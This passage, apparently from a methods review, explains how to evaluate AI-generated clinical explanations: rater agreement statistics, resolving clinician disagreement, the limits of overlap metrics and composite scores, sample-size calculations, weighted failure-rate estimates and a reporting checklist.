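Written instructions may not be enough to make clinicians' ratings consistent. Burn and colleagues supplied them, but Krippendorff's alpha across the nine physicians was only 0.326. When two physicians compared notes from two models, they preferred the same one in 62% to 74% of cases, depending on the pair of physicians, compared with 50% expected by chance. Burn and colleagues also report a value of 0.009 for Kendall's W, another measure of agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since nine people ranking the notes at random would have an average W of about 0.11.

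Raters agree more often on a scale with fewer points, but part of the increase is due to chance. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) had 15 clinicians rate 250 health-related texts, images and videos on ten qualities with a four-point scale. Average exact agreement between two raters was 31% to 53%, depending on the kind of task. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", agreement rose to 59% to 80%. But two people choosing at random would agree half the time if there were two equally common answers, and a quarter of the time if there were four. Agreement of 59% may therefore be only slightly better than chance.

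Rare problems cause the opposite difficulty. Suppose two clinicians check 100 explanations for potential harm. They both call 2 harmful and 92 harmless, and each calls 3 others harmful that the other accepts. They agree on 94%, and each calls 5% harmful, so Cohen's kappa is:

(0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

Gwet's coefficient, an alternative that is less affected by rare answers, uses a different estimate of chance agreement. Here that estimate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the coefficient is:

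(0.94 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.93

*Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (2026) reports both Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's coefficient for its five raters. This is a good precaution, because the same ratings look poor on one measure and excellent on the other. The raw counts are even clearer, since the clinicians agreed on only 2 of the 8 explanations that either of them called harmful.

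### When clinicians disagree

How researchers should handle disagreement between clinicians depends on its cause. If a clinician overlooked part of the image or misread a question, a short discussion can resolve it. If several clinicians use a scale differently, the researchers need to clarify the instructions and collect those ratings again. But sometimes two competent doctors disagree about whether an opacity suggests pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung. Training won't remove that disagreement, and researchers should report it as a finding.

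Clinicians should give their first ratings independently, and researchers should calculate agreement from those ratings, because agreement after a discussion mostly measures how well the discussion went.

Asgari and colleagues had a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience resolve differences between the two reviewers. This gives each text a single final rating, but it gives one person's opinion a lot of weight. Their senior clinicians were part of the company's team, and an outside expert would have been a better choice.

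Averaging is a poor way to settle questions about harm. Ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as 4, 4 and 3, but the 1 came from a clinician who saw something seriously wrong. It is safer to use the majority's answer for usefulness and completeness, and to have a senior clinician review any explanation that even one rater considers likely to cause major harm.

Removing the explanations that raters disagree on would make the remaining ratings look more reliable than they are. Researchers can instead keep them and report a range of failure rates. In Bao and colleagues' study, three experts judged 209 explanations of depression symptoms. All three rejected 25, and they were split on 98. The failure rate was therefore 12% if we count only explanations that all three rejected, and 59% if we count those that at least one rejected.

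### Which method should do which job?

| Method | Good use | What it can't settle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and ROUGE | detecting that a new version writes differently | whether the change is an improvement | reasoning, with some support from studies |
| BERTScore | finding possible paraphrases that word overlap misses | whether one wrong word reverses the meaning | studies |
| Fact checks | flagging a wrong side, negation or number | whether the explanation is useful | studies of errors, and reasoning about the checks |
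| Clinicians | deciding whether an explanation is acceptable | how the classifier reached its label | studies |

BLEU and ROUGE are good at detecting changes because they respond to small differences in wording. If a developer changes the software only to make it faster, the new version should produce the same explanations as the old one, so ROUGE-1 between the two sets of outputs should be 1. This comparison doesn't need references. If the score falls to 0.80, the developer knows that the explanations have changed and can read the ones that changed most.

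BERTScore helps to sort explanations with low ROUGE scores, meaning little word overlap. If BERTScore is relatively high, the explanation may be a sound paraphrase, like candidate A. If BERTScore is low too, the explanation may give a different reason or discuss something irrelevant. A clinician has to judge the explanation in either case.

Separate checks for side of the body and negation are worthwhile because models often get these details wrong. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) examined summaries of reports on procedures to remove blood clots from brain arteries, and about 45% of the invented details gave the wrong side. In Asgari and colleagues' notes, 56 of the 191 unsupported statements wrongly negated a fact, mostly in the care plan. A program can compare numbers after converting units, so that 3 cm matches 30 mm but not 3 mm.

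Some checks work without a reference. Candidate C accompanies the label "pneumonia: positive" but describes the consolidation as inconsistent with pneumonia, so a program could flag the contradiction from the label and the explanation alone, even if the label is wrong.

An explanation that fails a check should go to a clinician rather than be rejected automatically, because the program may have misread the sentence or the reference may be wrong. An LLM judge could also help flag explanations, once researchers have tested it on planted errors and accurate paraphrases.

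Clinicians make the final decision on whether an explanation is acceptable. McKinney and colleagues describe human review within a clinical workflow as the gold standard, but note that it is hard to scale and that reviewers may not reach a consensus.

### Why an average of scores hides errors

Researchers sometimes combine several scores into one number to reduce the influence of any single score. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, did this in a study of clinical notes that language models wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The study tested whether notes improved when a model worked through a problem before answering. The overall score was a simple average:

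composite = (sum of the seven scores) ÷ 7

The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The chrF++ score measures overlap in both words and runs of characters, and the ClinicalBERT score is BERTScore computed with a clinical language model.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.523 | 0.422 | −0.101 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.222 | 0.183 | −0.039 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.319 | 0.268 | −0.051 |
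| METEOR | 0.388 | 0.305 | −0.083 |
| chrF++ | 0.456 | 0.353 | −0.103 |
| BERTScore | 0.872 | 0.860 | −0.012 |
| ClinicalBERT score | 0.827 | 0.789 | −0.038 |
| **Composite** | **0.515** | **0.454** | **−0.061** |

Five of the seven scores measure overlap in words or characters, so the average counts much of the same evidence several times. The scores also have different ranges. BERTScore has a seventh of the nominal weight but accounts for only 3% of the fall, while ROUGE-1 and chrF++ together account for 48%.

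BERTScore changes little here partly because its range is narrow. If these are raw RoBERTa-large scores with a baseline of about 0.83, rescaling would turn them into roughly 0.25 and 0.18. The fall would then be 0.07 instead of 0.012, and the composite would change too, although the notes would be the same.

The notes that GPT-5.4 wrote with reasoning were probably worse, as the composite score indicated, since two LLM judges also gave them much lower grades. But the composite's fall of 0.061 doesn't show whether those notes had wrong doses, missing diagnoses or just different wording. No clinicians rated the notes, so the study can't show how many of the differences would have mattered to a patient.

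The pneumonia example shows how an average can hide a serious error. The earlier calculations give four of Faisal's seven scores for all three candidates.

| | A: paraphrase | B: wrong side | C: negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.235 | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.800 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.235 | 0.875 | 0.941 |
| METEOR | 0.123 | 0.874 | 0.980 |
| **Average of the four** | **0.15** | **0.87** | **0.92** |
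| Side check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negation check | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average of all six** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.78** |

Averaging the scores doesn't remove a fault they all share. Even with two perfect fact checks added to the average, the wrong explanations still score far higher than the correct ones, because four high scores outweigh one failed check. A failed check therefore has to count separately from any average.

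Researchers who must choose one system from many may still want a single ranking. They can first exclude systems with too many major errors, then rank the rest by the share of explanations that clinicians accept. They can report each automatic score in its own column as additional information.

### How many explanations should clinicians rate?

A correlation between a score and clinicians' ratings is uncertain if it comes from a small sample. The Fisher approximation gives a rough 95% interval. It first transforms the correlation r, because the possible values of r are bounded by −1 and 1:

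z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of rated explanations. For r = 0.3, z is 0.310. With 50 explanations, the standard error is 1 ÷ √47 = 0.146, so the interval for z is:

0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = 0.024 to 0.595

Converting both ends back into correlations gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.53. The score could be almost useless, or its correlation with clinicians' ratings could be higher than any of the overall correlations in Clinciu and colleagues' study and *e-ViL*. With 300 explanations, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.40. An interval of 0.25 to 0.35 would require about 1,270 explanations.

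These calculations assume that the explanations are independent. If three systems explain the same 100 X-rays, the 300 explanations contain less information than 300 explanations of different X-rays, because a difficult image affects all three systems. Researchers can account for this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random set of X-rays from the data, keeping all the explanations of each one, and recalculating the correlation each time.

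They also have to decide how to divide the clinicians' time. Suppose the budget covers 900 ratings, a score correlates at 0.40 with the true quality of explanations, and one clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.326, the alpha in Burn and colleagues' study. The last column corrects for noise in the ratings, treating the reliability as known.

| Raters per explanation | Explanations rated | Expected correlation with the ratings | 95% interval after correction |
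|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.23 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.53 |
| 9 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

Rating more explanations with fewer raters each gives a more precise answer, although the rating for each explanation is noisier. But researchers can't measure agreement with only one rating per explanation, so 300 explanations with three raters each is a reasonable compromise. To decide whether a particular explanation is safe, it is more useful to add raters for that explanation.

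### Rating flagged explanations and a sample of the rest

Automatic checks can direct clinicians to the explanations that are most likely to be wrong. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, used low ROUGE-L scores and similar signals to find texts for review. The researchers then picked out examples of safety errors. They rightly didn't use these examples to estimate how common such errors were, since a sample chosen because it looks suspicious will usually exaggerate the failure rate.

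Researchers can correct for this if they also rate a random sample of the explanations that passed the automatic checks. For example, if the checks flag 100 of 1,000 explanations, the sample would come from the other 900.

| | All explanations | Rated | Failed | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **190** | **29** | **110** |

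Simply dividing the failures by the number of rated explanations gives 29 ÷ 190 = 15.3%. This is too high because the clinicians rated every flagged explanation but only a tenth of the others. Each failure in the second group therefore represents ten explanations, and the weighted rate is:

(20 + 9 × 10) ÷ 1,000 = 11%

The 95% interval is roughly 6% to 16%, almost entirely because of the uncertainty about the 900 explanations that weren't flagged.

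The sample also shows how many failures the checks miss. Flagged explanations failed twice as often as the others (20% compared with 10%), so the checks were of some use, but they caught only 20 of an estimated 110 failures (18%). The other 90 could be estimated only because clinicians also rated explanations that hadn't been flagged.

Concentrating on flagged explanations makes the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. A simple random sample of 190 would have estimated the rate to within about 4 percentage points instead of 5, but it would have found only about 21 failures instead of 29. The better choice depends on whether the researchers mainly want an accurate failure rate or examples to fix.

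If all 90 explanations in the random sample had passed, the true failure rate among those not flagged could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 explanations.

### A reporting checklist

McKinney and colleagues recommend published guidelines such as TRIPOD-LLM for medical studies of language models and FLAIR for radiology. The checklist below adds what readers need to interpret scores and ratings of explanations. "Study" means published data show the problem or researchers have used the step. "Reasoning" means the step follows from statistics or from how the scores work.

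| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the cases, and how many explanations were of wrong labels | Reasoning |
| What the raters saw, whether they knew the source of each text, and whether the set included references | Study: the digital scribe and handoff-note studies |
| The number of raters, their specialties and their training | Study: Yang and colleagues, Asgari and colleagues |
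| The exact wording of each question, with separate results for each | Study: the handoff-note study; reasoning about totals |
| The number of major and minor errors, and the definition of "major" | Study: Asgari and colleagues |
| Agreement on each question before any discussion, with raw counts for rare problems | Study: Croxford and colleagues, Cornelisse and colleagues |
| How the researchers settled disagreements, and the failure rate under a stricter and a more lenient rule | Study for using a senior clinician; reasoning for reporting both rules |
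| Each automatic score separately, with its software and settings | Study: Faisal's separate results, Post's tests of BLEU settings |
| The share of explanations that each fact check flagged, and its results on planted errors | Reasoning |
| The correlation of each score with the ratings, its 95% interval, and the same correlation for text length | Reasoning for the interval; study for length |
| The number of flagged and unflagged explanations rated, and the weighted failure rate | Reasoning |
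| Any separate test of faithfulness, or a statement that there was none | Study: the tests of generators without access to the classifier |
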